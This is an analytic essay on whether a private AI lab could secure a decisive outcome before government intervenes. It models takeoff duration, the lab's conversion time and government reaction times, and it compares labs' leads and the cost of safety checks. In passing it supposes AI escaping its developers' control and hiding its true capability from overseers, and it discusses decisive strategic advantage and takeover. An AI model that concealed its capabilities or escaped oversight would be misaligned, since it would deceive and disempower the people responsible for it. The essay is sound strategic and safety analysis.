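# Could a private AI lab secure the outcome before government can act?

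## The question and the two durations to compare

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and several are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field. Researchers who take that prospect seriously expect its arrival to be dangerous. The AI might escape its makers' control, or the people who control it might use it to dominate everyone else. Some plans for surviving this period rely on the leading company to reach superintelligence first, keep it under control, and use it to protect the world from less careful developers.

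Such a plan aims at a *private exit*, in which a private lab itself brings the dangerous period of AI development to a safe end before a government takes over the decision. The safety has to last, so the lab must also reach a *secure outcome*, in which neither its own AI, nor a rival, nor a government can soon undo that safety.

There are two reasons to think a company could secure the outcome before a state does, even though states have the armies and the courts. The first is that in mid-2025, as far as the public knew, no government or international organisation ran a frontier project of its own, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) The second is that AI may improve suddenly. Whoever has the first system to do so would then control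 what happens next and could act "without going through the usual government-lobbying channels", as the blogger Scott Alexander puts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If AI improves slowly instead, everyone sees it coming and the outcome emerges from ordinary politics and competition. People's views on whether a company could act first therefore tend to depend on how fast they expect AI to improve.

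### How the argument came to turn on speed

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog. Hanson expected AI to transform the world as industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. Yudkowsky thought that AI able to improve AI would race ahead within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

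The debate takes its vocabulary from *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom used *takeoff* for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He sorted takeoffs by what they leave people time to do. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so political institutions can adapt. In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, governments could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," and people can rely only on preparations already in place.

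His reason for taking the shorter durations seriously fits in one line, which the researcher Katja Grace set out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover, as Bostrom called it, is the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement increases the effort going into the next. Grace illustrated how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small makes no difference for a long time. If Google's products did most of its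 employees' thinking, the same 10% improvement would make the next one arrive almost 10% faster.

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace reconstructed his argument in ten steps and did not think it held. The step she considered most controversial was the claim that rapid progress before the crossover must either turn explosive or mean that the crossover is near. In much of the later work on takeoff, researchers try to replace that step with something measurable. They study the *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own algorithms and data, without needing more chips. The natural time to look for one is around *full research automation*, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the *returns to research effort*, written r. Progress speeds up if r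 is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For a lab that hopes to secure the outcome, *takeoff* is therefore best defined as the period from AI that can do nearly all AI research to AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field.

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), makes the best-known case for a slow takeoff. It contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy. Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any invention first, because it is easier to build. A slightly worse superintelligence would already transform the economy and the balance of military power, so no lab would jump to a commanding position in a world that AI had not yet changed. As a test, he predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will complete a doubling within four years before it first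 doubles within one. Although Christiano is known as a gradualist, Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Yudkowsky replies that progress may look abrupt to governments and others living through it, even if it is smooth on some scale that historians later construct. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so AI that could already drive may barely show up in economic statistics, but nobody needs a permit to build something catastrophic. An AI might also hide how capable it is until hiding no longer matters. Capabilities can also stay out of view without any deceit through *internal deployment*, in which a lab uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it to customers. If the best models are doing research inside the company, outsiders judge the state of the art by products that lag behind it. Officials could therefore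 be late even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth.

The third position accepts that AI may advance very fast but denies that a company will be left in charge of it. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government will step in before superintelligence. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, mainly because startups cannot keep a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, and because nobody would accept a chief executive with personal command of the most powerful weapon in existence. He did not expect officials to be quick or competent, and his own examples show very different government response times. In 2020 the United States went from complacency about Covid to shutdowns and trillions of dollars of appropriations within weeks. After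 Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, more than two years passed before the full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb began.

Bostrom had assumed something similar ten years earlier. He wrote that once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence was near, intelligence agencies would start watching the relevant groups, and any project that made enough progress could be "promptly nationalized". Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage as an example of political naivety, partly because Bostrom wrote as if technology firms were not already tied to the national security apparatus. A state with such ties may hear of a breakthrough sooner, but it may also be slower to act against a partner.

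Opinion has not converged since. Seth Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, reports talking to many people in AI safety who are certain that governments will not intervene in time to matter, and to others who are equally certain that they will. He thinks a lab could escape a fully motivated government only if takeoff were "quite fast". How fast it would have to be depends on how quickly the government can act, which people who argue about takeoff seldom estimate.

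### The comparison as an inequality

Four durations matter, two for each side. The lab needs the takeoff itself, T, and then its *conversion time*, C, which is the time it takes to turn superior AI into a secure outcome. The state needs to get through its *notice lag*, N, the time between a dangerous advance inside a lab and a government's understanding of it, and then its *reaction time*, R, from that understanding to an order that is obeyed. The lab finishes first if

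T + C < N + R

People often leave out C and treat superintelligence and victory as the same event. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale calls C "breakout time" and rightly asks how long somebody would have to control a superintelligence before the advantage became decisive. If a few hours were enough, a single rogue employee could gain that advantage. If it depends on factories or laboratories, whoever controls the superintelligence has to stay in control while people build things.

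That question draws on Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition, including states. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that he spoke of "complete world domination". Such an advantage is one possible way to secure the outcome, but it would be hard for a company to achieve. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Grace answered that this may be so, but that it would have been hard for any small group inside the project to do it. In the same discussion, Christiano said he thought an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. He allowed for an exception if capabilities jumped quickly and caught the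 world by surprise, which depends on how T compares with N.

The inequality is only valid if both clocks start at the same moment. The lab's clock starts when its AI can do nearly all AI research. The state's clock starts at the dangerous advance that officials have to notice, and nothing guarantees that these coincide. Let D be the interval from the start of takeoff to that advance, negative if the advance came earlier. The condition becomes

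T + C < D + N + R

Changing D alone can change who finishes first, even if the other four durations stay fixed. As an invented example, suppose that takeoff and conversion take six months each, so the lab finishes at twelve months, and that noticing and reacting take the government four months each. If the automation of research is itself the advance that officials have to notice, D is zero and the government acts at eight months, four months before the lab finishes. If nothing alarming happens until the AI surpasses every human hacker, six months into the takeoff, the government acts at fourteen months, two months too late. If an earlier model helped somebody build a biological weapon a year before takeoff, the government has its order in force four months before takeoff begins.

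Much of the disagreement described above is about D, though it is expressed in other terms. Christiano expects the world to be visibly transformed before any lab gets far ahead, which makes D strongly negative. Yudkowsky expects no useful warning. Aschenbrenner treats government involvement as a matter of "not if but when" and leaves open whether officials will realize what is happening a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or in the middle of it. The answer can also depend on how takeoff is defined. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, counted from the first AI near human level rather than from full research automation, which could come years later. Taking a long T from one definition and a short N from another means comparing durations with different starting points.

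The sums are also a simplification, because the durations within each one may overlap. A lab can begin conversion before takeoff is over, and an official can order a precautionary halt before fully understanding the situation. R also depends on a government's willingness to act as well as its capacity. If a government understands the situation and decides to leave the lab alone, R is infinite and the lab has all the time it needs.

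### Stopping, controlling or running a lab

R also depends on what the government wants the order to achieve. To *stop* a lab, it has to tell the lab to cease training or using a model, and then enforce the order. To *control* a lab, it has to make or approve the important decisions while the company keeps operating. To *run* a lab, it has to supply the management, security and money itself.

Stopping a lab requires the least from officials. They need legal authority and someone to serve the order on, but they don't need to know what the lab should do instead. Herd believes existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough for officials to threaten a lab with legal action immediately, though he says he has no legal expertise and got his list of suitable powers from chatbots.

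To control an AI lab, a government needs people who understand the work and can keep up with it. Bostrom's 2025 paper describes how Washington manages this with defence contractors through security clearances, government staff posted inside the plants, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive make firms disclose capabilities and put government orders first. An AI lab could get similar treatment. Under *soft nationalization*, the state increasingly controls a lab through rules, contracts and orders while the lab stays privately owned. Aschenbrenner's own forecast is closer to this than to outright seizure. But ordinary rule-making would be too slow in a fast takeoff. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which has to be directed by commanders using their judgement rather than by regulations. To keep control at that speed, the government would need officials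 inside the company with the authority to decide on the spot.

Running a lab is a much larger undertaking. Aschenbrenner imagines the leading companies merging, a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. He wants a couple of years' notice for this, which a government that starts only when takeoff starts is unlikely to have.

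Of the three, informal control might come soonest, even before stopping. Herd imagines two officials who visit each leading lab, explain that nothing is official yet, and ask to follow its progress. They need no statute for that, and once a government has people in the building, both N and R are shorter. Companies and their investors, in turn, can lengthen R. Bostrom proposes that AI companies make expropriation as difficult and costly as the law allows and spread their data centres across several countries. He intends this to protect against seizure while leaving the host government its power to halt development, but machines in another jurisdiction are harder to switch off as well as harder to seize.

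The shortest of these times is the one that matters for whether a private lab could secure the outcome first. A government can prevent a lab from settling the outcome alone by effectively halting it, even if the government couldn't run the lab itself. The common arguments that the state is too clumsy to build superintelligence may well be right, but they don't show that it couldn't halt a lab in time.

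### Why speed is not enough

A lab that acts before its government can still fail to secure the outcome. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the challenges of an intelligence explosion will arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. This applies to the lab as well as the government. If the lab's AI does not reliably do what the lab intends, a quick takeoff only makes the disaster happen sooner.

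The lab must also have a large enough lead over its rivals. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that no threshold of superintelligence gives a state supremacy just for crossing it a week before its rivals, and the same holds for companies. A small lead could grow quickly once one developer automates its research, but theft of the model could erase that lead overnight.

These requirements conflict. Aschenbrenner imagines a lab whose safety measurements are ambiguous, deciding whether to delay its next training run by three months while a rival catches up. The delay would add three months to T. A careful lab gives its rivals more time to catch up and its government more time to notice, so the labs best placed to secure the outcome before government can act are likely to include those that cut their safety work short.

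## Estimating how long a software-driven takeoff would last

When AI takes over the research at an AI company, progress jumps because the company has far more research labour than it had before. The takeoff could then last a few months or many years, depending on the size of that jump and on the returns to research effort, r.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a software-driven takeoff simply enough to work through by hand. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Better software then gives the company more research labour, which produces still better software, while the amount of hardware stays the same. "Software" here covers every source of AI progress except more computing power: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning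 and the tools around a model.

In their model, Davidson and Houlden measure software progress in doublings. Each doubling is an improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has produced half of recent AI progress, with growing computing power producing the other half. One year of AI progress at the recent pace therefore equals two years of progress from software alone, or eight doublings.

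The model needs four inputs, and they give a range for each:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The distance to the limits is how much more software can improve before no algorithm could get more out of the same hardware. The last input, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. It is well below 1 because researchers duplicate each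 other's work and share the hardware for their experiments.

One rule then gives the length of each doubling from the length of the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden also lower r by the same amount after every doubling until it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

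### A run with the median inputs

An eightfold speed-up cuts the three-month doubling time to 0.375 months, so the first doubling takes about eleven days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, and 2^−0.05 is about 0.966. The second doubling therefore takes 3.4% less time than the first.

At eight doublings a year, a limit eleven years of progress away is 88 doublings away, so r falls by about 0.014 with each doubling. It drops below 1 after fifteen doublings. By then a doubling takes eight and a half days, and each later one takes longer than the one before. The first 24 doublings, equal to three years of AI progress at the recent pace, take about 7 months. The next 24 take another 19 months.

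Whether T is closer to 7 months or 26 depends on how much progress AI needs to get far beyond the best humans. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. After a jump of that size, AI that already matched top researchers would be well ahead of people in many fields.

Six years of progress would be a million-fold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to translate that into abilities. By that estimate, the lab would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert to 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the margin between a top expert and a median one. That is closer to the definition of the end of takeoff,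 so the six-year column below probably matters more.

Changing r and leaving everything else alone gives very different takeoffs:

| r at the start | Time for three years of progress | Time for six years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27 months | more than 200 years |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 26 months |
| 1.9 | 4 months | 5 months |

At 0.8, the eightfold jump wears off, and by the 24th doubling each one takes three months again, as it did before AI took over the research. The 200-year figure means only that software alone would not be enough and the lab would have to wait for more chips. At 1.9, the second three years' worth of progress takes only 26 days, and towards the end software doubles in less than a day.

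Doubling the initial speed-up halves every duration in the table. With r at 1.2, three years' worth of progress takes about 29 months if the speed-up is 2 and less than two months if it is 32. So even if two people agree about r, their estimates of T can still differ by a factor of sixteen.

### Which inputs are guesses

Very little of this rests on measurement. The estimate of r starts from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that, for image-recognition models, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden double this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to about 4 to allow for improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer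 get ever more hardware on which to look for easy improvements. Finally, they subtract 0.5 to reach 1.2, since they expect returns to worsen before AI automates the research.

Someone else could reasonably make these adjustments differently and get an r below 1. The doubling for capability seems the weakest adjustment. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden leave capability out, count only reductions in the cost of running an AI, and get an r between 1 and 2. They take this as a sign that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1, but they don't apply the two reductions for fixed hardware there. Applying them, as the main estimate does, would lower the range to roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

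The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to 10 times for software alone. When asked in the same survey about the possible sources of speed-up one by one, they gave answers that implied 28 times. A standard economic formula gives 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because less capable AI will already have made the easiest improvements.

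They are least sure about the distance to the limits. A human brain uses about 10^24 computing operations to learn over a lifetime, and they suppose that training the first AI to automate research will take 10^28. If so, training could become ten thousand times more efficient before it matched the brain. They then add another four to ten factors of ten for ways to beat the brain, such as better learning material and freedom from biological constraints. They admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The value of p and the three-month doubling time are also their own judgements. They shortened Epoch's figure for training efficiency from eight or nine months to six, then halved it, again to allow for capability.

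### The spread of outcomes

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of the runs, and within four months in about 40%. Ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20% of the runs, and within four months in about 10%. The chance of six years of progress must lie between the figures for three and ten years, so it is between 20% and 60% for one year, and between 10% and 40% for four months.

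Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose to 32%, although one might expect a smaller explosion because earlier systems would already have used up the easy improvements. They attribute the increase to the more favourable inputs they gave this version, including a median r of 1.7. The result is therefore weak evidence that gradual automation makes takeoff faster, but it does show how sensitive the fast outcomes are to r.

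Davidson and Houlden make two assumptions about the lab's behaviour that affect T in opposite directions. They assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe, or assess legal risk, so a careful lab would take longer. They also hold the amount of hardware constant, but a real lab would keep adding chips for as long as it could, which would shorten T.

### Newer evidence on acceleration

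*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper isn't a fully independent check on his model.

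Their arithmetic is short. Averaged over the three subfields, the data imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace has to rise tenfold, which takes about eight and a half doublings, and they round this up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly today's rate for training efficiency. The total is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

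Starting from today's pace is cautious, because it leaves out the initial eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden estimate. But assuming that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last is bold. That figure comes from data in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress (an exponent of 1.40 on research labour). Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.6, on the grounds that people working in parallel get in each other's way. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply also depends on this exponent. With 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about three years instead of 17 months.

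The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have needed more hardware. That would make the estimates too high. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run.

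### Why the doublings cannot keep getting shorter

If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take just under 19 months in total (4.5/(1 − 0.76)). Software would become infinitely good less than two months after reaching the tenfold pace. Nobody expects this, and Chan and colleagues note that such equations break down in the limit. The open questions are what would stop the acceleration and whether it would stop before AI is far beyond the best humans.

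Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on generation time, the time AI takes to build a better version of itself. This differs from doubling time, because one generation might improve the AI by 10% or a hundredfold. Ord shows that progress can only become infinite at a finite date if generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite period. But if no generation can take less than, say, a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and the AI's capabilities are still finite at the end of it, however much each generation adds.

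Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short AI generations can get. An AI might rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out. Better methods for the main training run take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, people set the pace. Then AI shortens the generations and growth speeds up. Once generations are as short as they can get, growth is exponential at a fast but steady rate, and eventually it levels off.

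T could still be short, since a lab doesn't need infinite progress. Suppose each generation is worth one year of progress at the recent pace, so that six generations lead from automated research to AI far beyond the best humans. T is then 18 months if each generation takes three months, and six months if each takes one. Ord suggests that governments require leading labs to report their generation times, which would replace one of the guesses in these models with a measurement.

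### Training runs of three months or more

Training time is the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. According to Chan and colleagues, the main training run of a leading model can now take three months or more, however quickly researchers come up with ideas for it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this obstacle along with limited computing power. They accept that both would slow progress, but think the first AI able to automate its own development could still produce dramatically better AI within months.

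Davidson and Houlden argue that a lab can use some of its software improvements to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. They tested this in a variant of their takeoff model. In a typical explosion, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast by then, the lab needs a sixth doubling. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress within one year, which stayed just under 60%. Labs can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

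The variant assumes that training can keep getting faster, which Ord doubts. His doubt matters most for the fastest takeoffs. In the run with r at 1.9, the last three years' worth of progress happens in 26 days, which would be impossible if each new model took three months to train, unless a single model made most of that leap at once. His doubt matters less for the median run, because its pace never rises by more than about a third after the initial jump, so training times don't need to keep falling sharply.

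### Too little computing power for experiments

Researchers must test their ideas on the same chips the lab uses for everything else. If a lab has hundreds of times as much research labour but no more hardware, most of the new researchers may have to wait for chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering r and p, but they also assume that extra labour can always make up for scarce hardware to some extent. In their equations, ten times as much labour speeds up progress by the same factor whether or not hardware is plentiful. If hardware sets a hard cap on progress, adding labour eventually has no effect.

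The main evidence for such a cap, which Chan and colleagues report, comes from Whitfill and Wu. It suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given model size but make the models under study larger to the same degree.

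The reply is that many experiments may not have to grow. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and a huge AI workforce could improve these predictions. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40%. But some techniques work well only at large scale, and small experiments may not reveal them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the matter. This unresolved objection is probably the most important one, because a hard cap would end the explosion instead of slowing it.

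### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Automating 95% of research doesn't make it twenty times faster if people still have to do the remaining 5% at their usual speed. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by measuring only from the point when AI has replaced every researcher. If the takeoff instead starts when AI can do *nearly* all AI research, T includes the wait for the last few tasks to be automated.

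Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and others on an economy in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In that economy, an explosion can still happen despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last or how much those tasks will slow everything else down. Their reply therefore shows that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but it does little to help estimate how many months those tasks would add.

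The end of the takeoff presents a similar difficulty. In AI research, agents can make a change, measure the result and learn from it quickly. In biology and many other fields, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. An AI could therefore far surpass the best humans at AI research well before it does so in almost every field. Davidson and Houlden measure capability only by its usefulness for AI research, so their figures may be too short for a takeoff in the full sense.

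### Doubts about how far software can go

Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would make algorithms more than ten times as efficient. In the Forethought model, a tenfold gain corresponds to one year of AI progress, and the median run reaches it in less than three months. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the lab would advance rapidly for about three months, after which progress would depend on new chips again.

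Davidson and Houlden expect several factors of ten instead, mainly because the brain learns with far less computation than they expect the first such AI to need. That is a persuasive reason to think better algorithms exist, but it doesn't follow that a lab could find them quickly with the hardware it already has. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they expect would be much larger than any so far. The largest that Epoch has documented is a hundredfold drop, over three years, in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2.

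### A forecast that includes some of these limits

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It separates coding from research taste, two skills that Davidson and Houlden combine. Research taste means choosing the right experiments and learning the right lessons from them. The model also lets the lab's computing power grow during takeoff.

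In the model's median case, better research taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The forecaster Eli Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three. He then raised these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip production and the rest of the economy. His adjusted median takeoff therefore lasts between one and three years, while the unadjusted median is longer than three. Both medians somewhat overstate T because they count from fully automated coding, which AI will probably achieve before it can do nearly all AI research.

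The group's 2026 updates have changed this picture only slightly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) made co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's takeoff forecast a little faster. In August, the group began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, also allowed a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck makes takeoff last at least six months. The group now states that its forecasts describe AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They are therefore estimates of the time a lab would need if left alone, which is what T is supposed to measure.

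### Three lengths for the comparison

A short takeoff lasts 4 months. It requires either returns (r) near 1.9 and training times that keep falling, or enormous leaps within single generations of AI. The run with that r took four to five months. Ord's argument and the newer training simulations both count against a takeoff this short, but so many of the inputs are guesses that it would be a mistake to rule it out.

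A middle takeoff lasts 18 months, which is between the 7 and 26 months of the median run and within Lifland's range of one to three years. It also matches six generations of three months each. This length has the most support from the models of the three, though much of that support comes from people who share data and read each other's work.

A long takeoff lasts five years. If r is 0.8, the initial jump still delivers three years of progress in a little over two years. If the lab then returns to its old pace while it waits for new chips, the next three years of progress take about three years, and the total is just over five. The takeoff would last about as long if there were a hard limit on experiments, or if Erdil and Barnett are right. In all three cases the lab works at full speed throughout, so any pauses to check its own AI would add to the total.

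## Estimating how long a lab needs to turn its lead into a secure outcome

A company with superhuman software still has rivals, and police can enter the buildings that house its computers. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who want their country to reach AGI first what they would do with the year or so before everyone else catches up. They could sabotage the other projects, campaign for an international ban, license the technology to the runner-up, or enjoy the economic growth until rival systems arrive. He doubts that they have chosen. He also rejects "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI may only be able to suggest plans that its owners have already ruled out. A private lab needs a plan too, and the plan has to work without an army. The conversion time, C, is how long that plan takes to carry out.

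### What a lab with superhuman software still lacks

A lab can't entrust anything important to its AI until it has good reason to think the AI will do as intended. In late 2026, many people inside the leading companies lacked that confidence about much weaker systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. A company might still be able to use such a model safely in-house, but a lab needs more confidence in an AI meant to protect the world than in one it wants to sell.

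One mistake could also affect the whole AI workforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-authored the AI Futures Model, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their few best AIs, about ten "minds" will decide almost everything. Nobody yet knows how to reliably choose their values. He also said that security experts at the major labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their systems. An intruder who could alter a model, not just steal it, would make the lab's safety checks worthless.

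Even with a safe model and secure computers, the lab needs some way to affect what happens in other people's data centres. It needs physical power of its own, or the consent of those who have it. A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, described a trade-off in which having less technical ability means needing more political power, and vice versa. Either would be enough on its own if it were unlimited, but any realistic plan requires both.

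### How far ahead the leading labs are

In November 2026 no lab had a clear lead in released models. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On real tasks from Epoch's office, neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The race to full research automation, where a lead would start to matter most, therefore still looked open.

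Which lab is ahead also depends on the skill. When GPT-6 Astra came out earlier in the autumn, it scored 166 on the index against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Fable 5.1 three points ahead on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the next generation, with GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but poor at software engineering. A lab that leads on average could be behind in the skills it needs to automate its research.

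These gaps are short in calendar time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap from Epoch of eight points, or about four months, between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. At that rate, two points a month, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 equaled about a month.

Open-weight models show how soon a capability reaches everybody with enough hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then, so the result depends on the point in the release cycle. The major releases Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days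 behind at launch.

Other measurements mostly give a similar or longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* reports an average of three months, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI can complete. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to tests they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks may measure the lag more accurately.

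All these figures leave out models that labs keep private. Raschka notes that a closed lab may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, and the reporting on Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that both have such models. Their lead over the rest of the world could therefore be longer than three months, though this doesn't give either of them a lead over the other.

### What two months of safety checks would cost

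Suppose a lab automates all of its research three months before its nearest rival, which is a generous lead given the tie in November 2026. Both labs then improve their AI at the pace of the median run in the previous section, with equal hardware and without learning anything from each other. The leader stops improving its AI for two months to check that it is safe. The rival doesn't stop when it reaches the same stage.

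The table gives the leader's advantage when it has made three years' worth of progress. The last column expresses that advantage as extra research labour, showing how many times as many copies of its own AI the rival would have to run to do equally useful research.

| Time spent on checks | Lead left | Advantage in progress at the recent pace | Advantage in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 16 months | 1,300 times |
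| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 110 times |
| 2 months | 1 month | 5 months | 10 times |
| 3 months | None | None | None |

Two months of checks use up two-thirds of a three-month lead, but they cut the lab's research labour from 1,300 times its rival's to 10 times. In a faster takeoff, with r at 1.9, a lab gains even more by skipping the checks. By the time it has made six years' worth of progress, a rival three months behind has made less than one year's worth. Labs are therefore most tempted to skip the checks in the fastest takeoffs, which leave the least time to correct a mistake.

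A lab might lose less of its lead by running its checks while it continues training, or by assigning much of its AI workforce to safety research. If the rival also stopped for two months, the checks would not reduce the leader's lead over that rival. But competitors would need a reliable agreement to do that, or an order from someone with authority over both.

### Whether a small lead can win in a slow takeoff

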